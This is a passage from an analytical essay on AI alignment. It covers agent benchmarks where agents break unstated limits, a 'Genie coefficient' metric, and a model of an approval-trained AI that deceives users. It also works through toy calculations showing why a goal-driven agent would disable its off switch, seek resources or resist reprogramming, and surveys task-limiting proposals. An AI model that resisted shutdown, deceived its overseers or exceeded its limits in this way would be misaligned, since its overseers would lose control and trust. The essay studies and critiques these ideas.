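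In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's earphones so the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earphone each. A stereo recording would give each listener only half of the sound, so the agent has to switch the phone to mono. It also has to centre the balance slider, which is so far to the right that one listener would hardly hear anything. The agent can see both settings if it looks. Across eleven models, the agent switched to mono in 89 percent of attempts, but did both in only 11 percent.

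The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 percent of the scenarios and met 73 percent of the requirements in an average scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5 percent, and the weakest, a small open model, passed 4.9 percent. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 passed 44.9 percent, but its successor, GPT-5.2, passed only 33.7 percent. Letting models think for longer changed their scores by between −3.4 and +1.5 points.

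Most of the failures that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter describe began when an agent didn't check the situation before acting. When a user asked for old documents to be archived, 68 percent of agents never checked the files' review status, and they archived documents awaiting legal review along with the obsolete ones. In a lecture room, agents turned on captions on the phone when the sound and picture were going to a television. These agents behaved more like a hurried assistant than like the nanny, who knows about the objection and goes ahead anyway. One extra query would often have prevented the failure.

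The pass rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail in ordinary use. A program kept revising the scenarios until an AI failed them, and the researchers then kept only those that at least one leading model had failed and at least one had passed. The agents could not ask the user anything. Some scenarios depend on specialist knowledge, such as which variety of English the phone should use for captions when it doesn't support Swahili. Others depend on a judgement that a user might dispute. For example, somebody who is nearly deaf in one ear may have moved the balance slider on purpose. The models date from 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading ones.

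### Requests with a part missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares what happens when different parts of a request are unclear or missing. It uses 48 office and programming tasks, each written in seven versions. One version is complete, and the others leave the goal, the background information or the limits either unclear or missing. Five models ran every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs in total. A program checked separately whether the agent finished the intended job and whether it kept to the intended limits, including any omitted from the request.

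| What the request lacked | Finished the job | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal unclear | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background unclear | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Background missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits unclear | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the unclear and missing versions, a gap in the goal cut the share of finished jobs by 57.2 percentage points, while a gap in the limits cut it by only 2.1. When the limits were missing, agents finished the job in 77.5 percent of runs and broke the limits every time they finished. A user who looked only at the results would see nothing wrong in those runs, but would notice a missing goal because the work wouldn't get done.

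How an agent could have known about the limits matters a great deal. One task, finding three times for a customer meeting and drafting an invitation, comes in three versions. In the complete version, the request forbids the agent to open protected profiles or "validation packets", and the descriptions of the tools that open them warn that the contents are private and unnecessary. In the version with unclear limits, the request still forbids clearly secret material, but the descriptions present the same tools as part of submitting the work. The version with missing limits has no ban or warnings, and the request tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful".

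An agent given this last request had almost no way of knowing that the profile was off limits, though it could have asked, or had a general habit of opening only what a job strictly needs. Most human assistants would probably have opened the profile too. The 77.5 percent therefore measures what happens to an unstated limit when the instructions point the other way, not how readily agents override a wish they understand. When the request did state the limits, agents kept to them in 98.7 percent of runs, which is quite strong evidence against a genie that hears a prohibition and ignores it.

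The version with unclear limits is more troubling, because some of the prohibition remains. Agents still broke the intended limits in more than half of the runs, apparently because they gave more weight to a tool's helpful description than to a general warning about secrets. They asked the user a question in 31.8 percent of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 5.8 percent when the limits were unclear and 4.9 percent when the limits were missing. An agent can carry on without a limit, but a missing goal leaves it stuck, so it has to notice that something is wrong.

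Huang and colleagues did not answer the agents' questions, so they estimated the effect of answering. For each run in which an agent asked something, they replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete request. The estimated rate of full success rose from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the request lacked the goal, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when it lacked the limits, because so few agents had asked.

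Whether an agent asks questions also depends on the harness it runs in. DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked questions in 47.3 percent of incomplete tasks in the NullClaw harness and 3.0 percent in OpenClaw, though its grasp of human intentions was presumably the same in both. A developer who wants a system that checks before it acts may therefore make more progress by changing the harness than by waiting for a model that understands people better.

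Neither study isolates the case that Loosemore and Bensinger argued about. Researchers could do so by describing an action to a model and asking whether the user would object, then giving the same model a task in which that action is the easiest way to succeed. If the model predicts the objection and acts anyway, it has understood the wish but not honoured it. If it acts after failing to predict the objection, it has misunderstood the wish. The first question is needed to tell these cases apart because the task log would look the same in both.

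### The Genie coefficient

*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"*, by Schneier and Raghavan (July 2026), proposed a standard measure of the gap between what a user asks an AI to do and what the AI does. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, economists' measure of inequality. Schneier and Raghavan don't offer a formula, and they expect medicine, law, programming and other fields to each need their own tests.

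They want to score two kinds of behaviour. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes a request literally and delivers something nobody wanted. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. A "golem" genie does what the user wanted but disregards whatever is in its way. Asked for a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers to improve its odds in the online queue, crowding out everyone else. These correspond roughly to misreading a request and overdoing it. Neither category includes ordinary mistakes, such as fetching the second quarter's figures instead of the third's, or attacks in which an outsider tricks the AI.

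The standard is what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean, which requires human judges. Applying it would have changed the results of *AM-Bench*, because Huang and colleagues held every agent to the limits in the complete request, even agents given a version without them. A reasonable person told to use any material that looked useful would not have known about those limits either, so many of the runs with the incomplete request would not count as genie behaviour.

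Schneier and Raghavan want test designers to make the temptation real. The agent would work in a sealed copy of a real system, with tools it can misuse and some tasks that it cannot complete honestly. Some tests would put the same request in several situations that call for different responses. Their rules for scoring are as follows:

- Score misreading and trampling both separately and together.
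- Judge a system by its worst behaviour, not its best.
- Run the same model in harnesses that give it more or less freedom, to find out which restrictions work.
- Weight each failure by the harm it would do.
- Report the score alongside some measure of useful work, because an agent that refuses everything, or never stops asking questions, would otherwise look perfect.

Weighting failures by harm can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent misreads ten requests in a hundred, wasting a few minutes each time, and the judges give each failure a harm of 1. Another agent fails only once in a hundred requests, by breaking into an airline's database, which the judges rate at 50. The second agent has a tenth as many failures but causes five times as much total harm. The rule about worst behaviour also affects the results. When the limits were unclear in *AM-Bench*, agents did the job within them in 33.7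 percent of runs, but only 23.5 percent of the combinations of task, model and harness succeeded in all three attempts.

The two kinds of genie, Dionysus and the golem, can be hard to tell apart. In one of the Dionysus examples, an agent asked to get a refund for a bad toaster sends the shop a legal threat on a fake letterhead. But this agent understands that the user wants a refund and lies to get one, which sounds more like the golem. Judges who see only the result will often have to guess whether the agent misunderstood the user or went too far, so their separate scores for the two failures will be no more accurate than those guesses.

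One reader of the essay doubted that anyone can seal off a realistic copy of a large system, and pointed to a recent case in which AI models had broken out of a test. Another said that an agent has too many possible courses of action for any test to cover, and that agents may learn to recognise when they are being tested. A good score therefore deserves more distrust than a bad one, because an agent that behaves well may have noticed the test, or the test may not have included the situations that would tempt it to misbehave.

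The most forceful objection concerned legal liability. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that users should be responsible only for the plain intent of their instructions, and that anything beyond it is the AI's misbehaviour. A reader replied that a company that builds a bridge from steel known to fail one time in ten can't excuse itself by saying it didn't intend a collapse, and that people who use an unreliable agent likewise know it is unreliable. This seems right, but it is an argument about who should pay for the damage. The measurement would be useful either way, just as a bridge builder needs to know how often the steel fails.

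The essay also mentions an experiment in which AIs under pressure used tools they had been told not to use. This experiment is more relevant to the old argument than the missing limits in *AM-Bench*, because its AIs had been given the rule they broke.

### The genie trained on approval

The literal genie and the nanny both try to bring about some state of the world. A system trained on people's approval could learn a different aim. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) describes a village with a genie at each end. Westly has been trained to maximise the wisher's belief that the wish came true, and does not care whether it did. Eastly thinks about the harm a wish might do, sometimes asks questions, and then grants, changes or refuses the wish.

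Westly stands for an extreme form of training on people's ratings. People can only rate what they can see, so the training rewards looking helpful, even when that differs from being helpful. Lewis-Sandy calls the result "structural deceit" and stresses that Westly is a limiting case, because developers of real systems combine ratings with other objectives and safeguards.

The example of Westly reverses the objection at the start of this section. A better understanding of people would make the literal genie safer, at least if it also cared about what they meant, but it would make Westly more convincing. A Westly that knows exactly what a villager wanted also knows what would persuade that villager that the wish had come true.

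Lewis-Sandy worked out mathematically when a village would switch from Westly to Eastly. Villagers find Westly pleasant to deal with and tend to blame themselves when a wish goes wrong, so they have little reason to switch individually. But they talk to one another, and their shared memory of harm grows. Under certain assumptions about how readily villagers listen to one another, everyone very probably ends up with Eastly once the share of villagers using it passes a critical level. Below that level, the village drifts back to Westly. The village must also be small enough to switch before a limited stock of resources runs out. Its size here is the number of people who judge independently, so a large crowd repeating the same few stories counts as small.

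Eastly's victory may not be good for the village. Eastly rates each option by adding up four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit), each multiplied by a weight, and never picks an option that it rates worse than doing nothing. But its weights may differ from the villagers'. Suppose that refusing a wish does 3 units of harm through aggression, which includes refusing to engage with people, while granting it does 1 unit through aggression and 4 through deceit. If Eastly gives aggression a weight of 1 and deceit a weight of 0.25, refusing scores 3 and granting scores 2, so Eastly grants the wish. Villagers who give both a weight of 1 would score refusing at 3 and granting at 5, so they would prefer a refusal. By then they may be unable to switch back, because in the model a village that has gone over to Eastly entirely never returns. Even if the weights are right, the village can't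 undo the switch when harm appears only afterwards.

The hopeful part of the model depends on villagers being able to tell afterwards whether a wish was granted. That is plausible for a broken toaster but much less so for medical or financial advice. It also becomes less plausible as Westly improves, because Westly's training rewards it for keeping villagers from finding out that a wish wasn't granted. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, people's sense that they had been misled was almost unrelated to how accurate the claims were. If villagers are no better at noticing, they will never gossip about Westly's failures, and the village will have no reason to switch.

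## The relentless agent: why a finished task may not end the effort

A machine has no reason to stop if its measure of success keeps rising, however slightly, as it works, like the one making sure of its thousand bolts. The usual illustration is the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which Mickey Mouse's broom floods the room. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, treated the broom as a program Mickey had written and explained why it would keep going even though it wasn't rebelling against anyone.

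### The broom and the cauldron

The program works out the expected utility of the actions open to it and picks one that scores high. Soares, in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, writes its utility function as

$$U = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is full} \\ 0 & \text{if the cauldron is empty} \end{cases}$$

This looks harmless because the broom has only one cauldron to fill and its utility can't go above 1. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk by Yudkowsky, uses the same function and contrasts it with the rule that a robot must never injure people or let them come to harm. That rule would give a machine work to do everywhere and for ever.

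But the broom can never be certain that the cauldron is full. There may be a slow leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron once and still sees a 0.01 chance that the job isn't done, and each further bucket cuts that chance to a tenth of what it was. The table also shows what happens if Mickey penalizes the broom 0.0005 for every bucket.

| Extra buckets | Chance it is not full | Gain from the latest bucket | Gain less a cost of 0.0005 |
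|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | | |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.0085 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | −0.00041 |

After $n$ extra buckets the expected utility is $1 - 10^{-(n+2)}$. It rises with each bucket but never reaches 1, so a broom that loses no utility by adding buckets never stops. Soares calls such a goal open-ended, even though it looks like a task with an end. Mickey wanted the broom to fill the cauldron and "not try too hard", but he wrote a program that uses any spare resources to raise the probability that the cauldron is full.

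With the charge, the broom stops after two extra buckets. The exact size of the charge hardly matters, since if Mickey makes it 500 times smaller, the broom pours only two more. A modest charge on effort therefore helps a lot here, and critics of the story are right that little was needed to stop the broom.

The penalty applies only to the broom's effort, so the broom still gives no weight to flooding the floor. When it fetches its first extra bucket, the cauldron is 99 percent likely to be full already, so the water will almost certainly end up on the floor. If a wet floor is as bad for Mickey as losing 0.05 on the same scale, the bucket's expected harm to him is about 0.05 and its expected benefit is 0.009. He would therefore prefer no extra buckets, but the broom pours two.

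The tenfold drop also overstates how much extra water can reduce the broom's doubt. More water settles a doubt about a leak but not one about a faulty water gauge. A broom that suspected the gauge would have to do something else, such as fetching a second gauge or keeping people away from the first, and a penalty per bucket would not limit those actions.

### Why the broom would guard its off switch

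Mickey tries to stop the broom with an axe, and every splinter grows into another broom. Soares thought this was realistic too, for a system that understands its surroundings well enough. Suppose Mickey has an off switch for the broom instead of an axe. The cauldron is still empty, and the broom expects a 10 percent chance that Mickey will use the switch before it has finished. If he doesn't, the broom has a 99 percent chance of filling the cauldron.

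- Leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891
- Disable the switch first: 0.99

Disabling the switch gains 0.099, eleven times as much as the first extra bucket. Each bucket carried subtracts 0.0005 for effort, so the broom would disable the switch even if that took as much effort as carrying 190 buckets. It would do so only because being switched off makes a full cauldron less likely. The utility function has no term for the switch or for the broom's survival.

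Once the cauldron is probably full, the broom has much less to lose from being switched off. It can gain at most another 0.01 by staying on, so a 10 percent risk of being switched off reduces its expected gain by at most 0.001. It would therefore leave the switch alone if disabling it took as much effort as carrying three buckets. An agent of this kind has most reason to resist while most of its work is still undone. This leaves it little time to resist on a one-minute errand, but on a year-long project it is in that position nearly all the time.

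The calculation assumes that the broom knows what the switch does and can disable it. Soares says that the builders of such a machine would have to deliberately design it not to look for ways to stop people from switching it off. In 2017 he knew of no design that fully worked, but he doesn't say that people could never switch off such a machine.

### Paperclips without end

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, from 2003, has a goal that can never be completed. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes the machine as conquering the world to get the resources for making ever more paperclips. It would keep going even without any doubt about its success, because every paperclip adds to its utility.

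A penalty on effort would eventually stop the broom, because it gains less from each bucket. But if every paperclip is worth the same and takes the same effort, a penalty too small to prevent the first paperclip is also too small to prevent the billionth. The paperclip example also makes the goal as silly as possible, to show that a machine could be extremely capable and still pursue nothing that people would think worthwhile. Soares answered the objection that a clever enough machine would give up such a goal as beneath it. He said a programmer could write a machine that did so, but could equally write one that never gets bored of searching for better actions.

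In a later version by Bostrom, the machine has to make exactly one million paperclips. As AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells it, the machine makes them but can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it eventually turns the whole solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

The second version has the same problem as the broom and is much easier to prevent than the first, though people often treat the two as the same story. A machine that is already sure of its count to within one part in a billion can gain at most a billionth of the value of its million paperclips by recounting. If it valued the solar system at even a millionth of those paperclips, it would leave the planets alone. That wouldn't stop the original maximiser, which could make trillions more paperclips from another planet. The counting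 machine causes disaster only if everything apart from the count is worth almost exactly nothing to it. This is possible, because a term that nobody writes into a utility function has a weight of exactly zero, but it is a demanding condition for a machine that learned its aims in some messier way.

### Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, is usually credited with the third example. Someone asks a machine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how often prime numbers occur, and the machine takes over the planet to build the computers it needs. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* attributes the idea to Minsky only tentatively. In its version, the machine uses up all the matter in the solar system and exterminates humanity in the process.

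One proof is enough, so this task has a much clearer end than making paperclips. The harm comes before that end, when the machine takes over the planet to find the proof. If the machine estimates a 50 percent chance of finding a proof with the computers it has and a 90 percent chance with all the computers it could build, taking over adds 0.40 to its expected utility, compared with the 0.009 that the broom gained by flooding the room. When Minsky made the suggestion, nobody knew whether there was a proof to find. If the hypothesis had been false, the machine could have kept adding computers for as long as it saw any chance of success.

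On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalled that Bostrom had used the same problem in his example of a machine that converts the solar system into computing material.

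Minsky's example depended on a problem so hard that a machine would seek a planet's worth of computers to solve it, and the proof showed that this problem wasn't that hard. Hardly anyone had expected this. Only days before, forecasters on the website Metaculus had put the likely date of a proof around 2035. The argument still holds, since anyone can substitute a harder problem, but the episode shows how badly people can misjudge what a task requires. A machine that misjudged a task in the same way might take far more resources than it needed.

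The proof is much weaker evidence about whether a machine would seize what it lacked, because Claude was not working under Minsky's conditions, in which the machine has nobody to direct it and not enough computers. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) attributes the result to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasted Alpöge's months of expert guidance with the results that OpenAI had obtained in October, mostly from single prompts. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes steering the work towards the right setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. So a person was choosing the direction for much of the time, and Claude had a company's computers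 at its disposal.

Snider (2026) is more hopeful in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*. Snider thinks that superhuman research arrived before any broad urge to act in the world, and that Claude can now be trusted alone on a computer for weeks. Snider would have expected security measures to catch Claude if it had broken into Harvard's mathematics department to look for someone else's solution, and no such break-in was reported.

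This is evidence against the strong claim that no machine could be this good at research without also grabbing for resources, but it is weaker evidence than Snider suggests. If the security measures were good, a model that might have misbehaved would have had little to gain by trying. One reader also asked how weeks of independent research differ from acting in the world. Another expected this kind of good behaviour to end the first time a superintelligence had a strong motive to end it, and producing a proof with a helpful employee gives a model no such motive.

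Yudkowsky took the proof as a bad sign, for a different reason. He said people had named a proof of the hypothesis in advance as the warning of dangerously advanced AI, and he compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He worries that the same methods should work on anything with a definite test, including building better AI. But Williams points out that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Minsky's machine has to be able to take over a planet, and Yudkowsky's reading makes that ability seem nearer, but both readings are about what AI can do and leave open whether it would want to.

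Checking the proof resembles filling the cauldron. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent programs checked it. Williams says the proof can be wrong only if all of these programs have bugs that nobody has noticed. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced their "full confidence" after about a day. A machine whose utility was 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise would still have a reason to write another checker, and then another, to reduce the remaining doubt.

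### Instrumental goals in general

The broom, the paperclip maximiser and Minsky's machine have different tasks, but all of them gain by staying switched on, and the last two gain by taking resources. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that this would hold for AI systems of almost any design. Bostrom's list of such instrumental goals, in *Superintelligence*, has five entries: survival, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, having better technology and having more resources. The general argument goes roughly like this:

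1. The system chooses actions by how well they serve some objective.
2. It can achieve most objectives better if it stays on, keeps the same objective and has more resources.
3. It knows this, and has some way of securing these things.
4. Securing them doesn't cost more than it gains, either by the system's own measure or because of how people would react.

If all four hold, the system will try to secure these things, even though nobody asked it to. People come into conflict with it because they control the off switch and use most of the resources. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* concludes that most goals would give a superintelligent agent an incentive to deceive its operators and resist attempts to change it. It adds that such an agent wouldn't automatically acquire either a lust for power or a sense of fairness.

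Keeping the same objective is the least obvious item. If Mickey offers to reprogram the broom to sweep the floor, the broom scores the offer with its current function. A broom that sweeps will leave the cauldron empty, so the score is close to 0, even though the reprogrammed broom would score a clean floor highly.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine sent for coffee will see that it will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, and so will acquire the subgoal of disabling its off switch. As he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He expected this from "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, stresses the words "more or less", because a machine whose goal is to be switched off would be an exception. Soares mentions another of Russell's examples, a robot that goes to the supermarket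 for milk and takes the safer of two roads. The robot chooses that road because it couldn't bring home the milk if it were wrecked, not because it fears death.

Almost everyone would be glad to own the robot that takes the safer road. An instrumental goal is a reason to act, and in the case of the milk it is a good one. Whether such a goal leads to harm depends largely on the fourth premise. A coffee robot in an office might face a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody will switch it off on its way. If disabling the switch carries a 1 in 50 chance that somebody notices and pulls out its battery, the robot does better to leave the switch alone. A cleverer robot that could hide what it had done, cutting the chance of discovery to 1 in 10,000, would do better to disable the switch.

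The two robots have the same objective. This makes the argument hard to test, because it predicts that a weak machine will behave well under supervision but may stop once it can misbehave without consequences. Both sides therefore expect the good behaviour seen so far. Defenders of the argument can fairly say that this is not a flaw in their reasoning, but the evidence has to come from weaker signs, such as what systems do when they believe nobody is watching.

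The same weighing of drawbacks counts against one item on Bostrom's list. Peter Salib, a co-author of the AI Frontiers essay, argued in 2024 that a rational AI may not want to build a more capable version of itself, because it would have no guarantee that the new version shared its goals. People face the same problem with AI. Salib's argument no longer holds if the AI has found a reliable way to pass on its goals.

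### Gallow's test of the thesis

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for the second premise mainly by example. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined it using decision theory. He imagined a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen basic desires and asked which choices it would be more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. He found that the agent leans towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its current desires, and give it more options later. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources or to do the other things on Bostrom's list.

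A small example illustrates the third tendency. A machine can let itself be switched off, or stay on and choose one of three projects. If it assigns random, independent values to the four outcomes, one of the projects will rank highest three times in four, so staying on will usually be its best option. For the other quarter of possible machines, being switched off ranks highest. With 99 projects, staying on is best 99 times in 100. These proportions depend on how the projects are counted. If five of the 99 are really the same project under different names, they should count as one.

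It is easier to see why random desires would not favor acquiring resources, since they can be about anything, including how things happen along the way. One machine may want iron to make paperclips, but another is just as likely to want the iron left in the ground. AI Frontiers reports that Gallow found some "grains of truth" in the thesis but concluded that Bostrom greatly overstated the case by making catastrophe the default outcome.

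This seems right about the thesis in its most general form. It is less useful for judging the machines people are likely to build, because nobody picks a machine's tasks at random. People ask for coffee, cures and proofs, which are all easier to get with more resources, and they hardly ever ask a machine to leave things as they are. For tasks like these, the tendency to seek resources may be much stronger than the average across all possible desires. The broom in the story also shows the tendencies that Gallow did find, since it leaves as little as possible to luck and would object to a new program.

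However, developers' choices also weaken Bostrom's argument. AI Frontiers explains that the classic argument treats a future AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. A system that learns from human writing does not start with goals chosen at random.

### Long tasks and wanting

The discussion so far assumes that the system has an objective and consistently pursues it. In November 2023, when language models showed few signs of wanting anything, Soares published a post whose title states its claim: *Ability to Solve Long-horizon Tasks Correlates with Wanting Things in the Behaviorist Sense*. A machine "wants" something in this sense if it keeps heading for the same result whatever gets in its way, whether or not it has feelings. A chess program "wants" to win because it keeps working towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays.

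Soares argued that the models of 2023 were bad at long projects and showed little sign of wanting things, and that these were more or less the same fact. A long project in a complicated world involves many surprises, so whatever completes it must be good at getting back on course. Some arithmetic makes the claim plausible. Suppose each step of a task has a 1 percent chance of meeting an obstacle. An agent that gets past nine in ten obstacles will, on average, get ten times as far as one that gives up at the first.

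| Steps in the task | Agent that gives up | Agent that gets past nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

The two agents are hard to tell apart on short tasks, but only the second has a real chance of completing a task of a thousand steps. A developer who rewards success on long tasks will therefore end up with something like the second agent, whether or not they intend to.

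Yudkowsky and Soares made this part of their case in their 2025 book. They argue that if developers reward a system for succeeding at many hard tasks, training strengthens whatever inside it keeps going in the face of difficulty. They also argue that the resulting wants may not be the ones the developers had in mind. The arithmetic doesn't support this separate claim, because the table would look the same if the second agent wanted exactly what its developers intended.

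The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits the first claim rather well. Snider counts 175,000 files of Lean code and thinks Claude's tenacity is "a big deal", because Alpöge would probably not have noticed if Claude had steered him towards an easier problem. Under Soares's definition, this tenacity counts as wanting the proof.

The safety of such an agent depends on whether it treats a person's objection as one more obstacle. A broken network connection and a colleague who asks it to stop can both keep the agent from finishing a task. If its training rewarded only finished tasks, it has had no reason to learn the difference. But developers can penalize an agent for getting around a prohibition and not for getting around a broken connection. The agents that Huang and colleagues tested nearly always kept to limits stated in the request, so an agent can evidently be both persistent and obedient,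 at least on low-stakes office tasks.

A chess program also shows that a system can pursue a goal within a boundary. It plays to win but doesn't resist when someone closes the window, because its only possible actions are moves on the board. An agent that works on a computer can change files and start programs, so the boundary would have to come from its goals.

### Systems that do not maximise

An AI Frontiers essay objected in May 2025 that language models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind". It read the classic argument as implying that better reasoning should come with a stronger tendency to maximise. But models, it argued, had become excellent reasoners largely by imitating people, and their goals seemed roughly human. The essay argued that it was hard to imagine one of them counting and recounting a pile of paperclips until it had used up the world. Amodei makes a similar complaint,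 that the pessimists assume a single, narrow goal.

If the broom has an even chance of losing interest after each extra bucket, it pours two extra buckets on average and has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of pouring more than ten. It stops without any change to its utility function or any penalty for effort. A flood requires a broom that takes the better-scoring action *every* time, however small the gain, which people filling cauldrons don't do.

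Soares would presumably answer that a broom that loses interest is no use for long projects, and that developers will train the habit out of it. AI Frontiers gives a similar reply to its own objection. Developers had begun to add a second stage of training, which rewards a model for correct answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. The essay compares this to the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies that people sometimes cannot understand. If imitation made the first models humanlike, the second stage may make them less so.

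According to Soares, the lack of a single overall goal is also less reassuring than it sounds. A large system with a modest task may contain parts that each try to maximise something of their own, such as the efficient use of memory. If the builders can't tell whether one of these parts is pursuing its aim without limit, giving the system a modest task does little to guarantee safety.

Bales assumes for his own purposes that insatiable agents will not appear in the coming decades, and offers some reasons why they might not. Present techniques may naturally produce restrained agents. People may also find restrained agents more useful, since unrestrained ones behave unpredictably. Tools with a person in charge may work better than independent agents, or governments may restrict the agents. Most of these reasons depend on what people decide to build and buy, and buyers can avoid only the unpredictability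 they see. A broom that penalises itself for each bucket it carries looks well behaved on an ordinary day. Its owner would have to reach for its switch while the cauldron was still half empty to learn that the broom also guards the switch.

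## Ways to give a task an end

A penalty for each bucket stops the broom from pouring forever, but the broom still floods the floor and guards its off switch. Researchers have proposed other ways to make a machine do one job and then stop. Some change how the machine chooses a plan, and others change its goal.

### Painting every car pink

The "task-directed AGI" that Yudkowsky favours is a genie whose jobs all have an end. The example in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* is an order to paint every car on Earth pink and do nothing else. The job sounds simple, but the machine would have to meet a long list of conditions:

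- It has to identify the goal. If a programmer holds a picture of a pink car up to its camera, it might try to get more pink pixels into the camera instead.
- It must not paint everything that might possibly count as a car, or use paint that goes on copying itself after the last car is done.
- It must not run over people who are in the way, or choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper.
- Its abort button has to stop everything it has set in motion, as well as the machine itself.
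- It should ask before it develops new technology or takes over more resources.

Even recognising that a job is complete can be difficult. A commenter on the entry passed on a story from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose team had taught a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot and then to put one there. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the cameras as if it were inside. The team fixed this by also giving the robot the positions of its own joints.

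Another commenter wanted the machine to learn most of these conditions from people's judgements, rather than have researchers solve each one by hand. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the machine would learn to avoid such plans. The reply was that people might not find out whether this works until the machine was already dangerous. Developers of language models have since relied heavily on this kind of learning. It works fairly well for stated limits, as the office tasks described earlier showed, but much less well for unstated ones.

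### Settling for good enough

Capping the broom's utility at 1 did not stop it, but the designer can also change its decision rule so that it accepts any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of filling the cauldron. This is *satisficing*, or settling for an option that is good enough. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* classifies this rule as a real task because the broom can find a plan that meets the threshold, carry it out and finish.

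But the rule also accepts the plans that it was supposed to prevent:

| Plan | Chance of a full cauldron | Passes at 95%? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry water until the cauldron looks full | 97% | Yes |
| Keep pouring until the workshop floods | 99.99% | Yes |
| Build a second machine that maximises the chance | 99.999999% | Yes |

As Arbital's *Mild optimization* points out, a plan that is almost certain to succeed also passes a 95 percent threshold. The broom's behaviour therefore depends on how it chooses among the plans that pass. It will probably carry water if it takes the first plan it finds, but it may build the second machine if it takes the plan that needs the least work, as a clever but lazy person might automate a chore. That machine would then flood the workshop, even though the broom never maximised anything.

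The threshold still gives some protection, because a maximiser prefers the flood to the ordinary plan, while the satisficing broom is indifferent between them. How much depends on how many of the acceptable plans are harmful and how easily the broom comes across the harmful ones.

### Penalising side effects

The designer could also penalise the broom for changing the world more than it has to. A *low-impact* agent compares the outcome of each plan with what would have happened if it had done nothing, and loses points according to the distance between the two:

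$$\text{score}(\pi) = U(\pi) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[d(o_\pi, o_0)\big]$$

Here $U(\pi)$ is how well plan $\pi$ does the task, $o_\pi$ is its outcome, $o_0$ is the outcome of doing nothing, $d$ measures the distance between the two outcomes, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The floor would stay dry if the broom did nothing, so a flood lowers the plan's score even if Mickey didn't mention floors. Researchers hope that "few side effects" will be much easier to define than "no bad side effects", because defining the latter requires an account of everything people care about.

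Arbital's *Low impact* describes how such a penalty could go wrong if people asked a machine to cure cancer. Suppose a cure earns the machine 100 points and would prevent ten million deaths a year. Suppose also that the machine loses a point for every 100,000 deaths by which the annual total differs from what it would have been otherwise.

- Cure cancer: 100 − 100 = 0
- Cure cancer, then kill ten million people a year in some other way: 100 − 0 = 100

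The penalty treats the lives saved as a side effect, so the machine cancels them out.

Exempting every consequence of completing the task would not fix the penalty, because it would also exempt the spread of self-copying pink paint, which is a consequence of painting the cars. To tell welcome consequences from unwelcome ones, the designer would need the account of human values that the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

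Arbital also suggests a more modest use for the measure. The machine would list the largest effects it expects from its plan, and its operators would decide which to allow. This looks more promising, because a measure can be much cruder if it only has to put ten million deaths on the list than if it has to weigh them correctly. This approach requires operators who read the list and a machine with no reason to influence what they approve.

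### Choosing at random from the best plans

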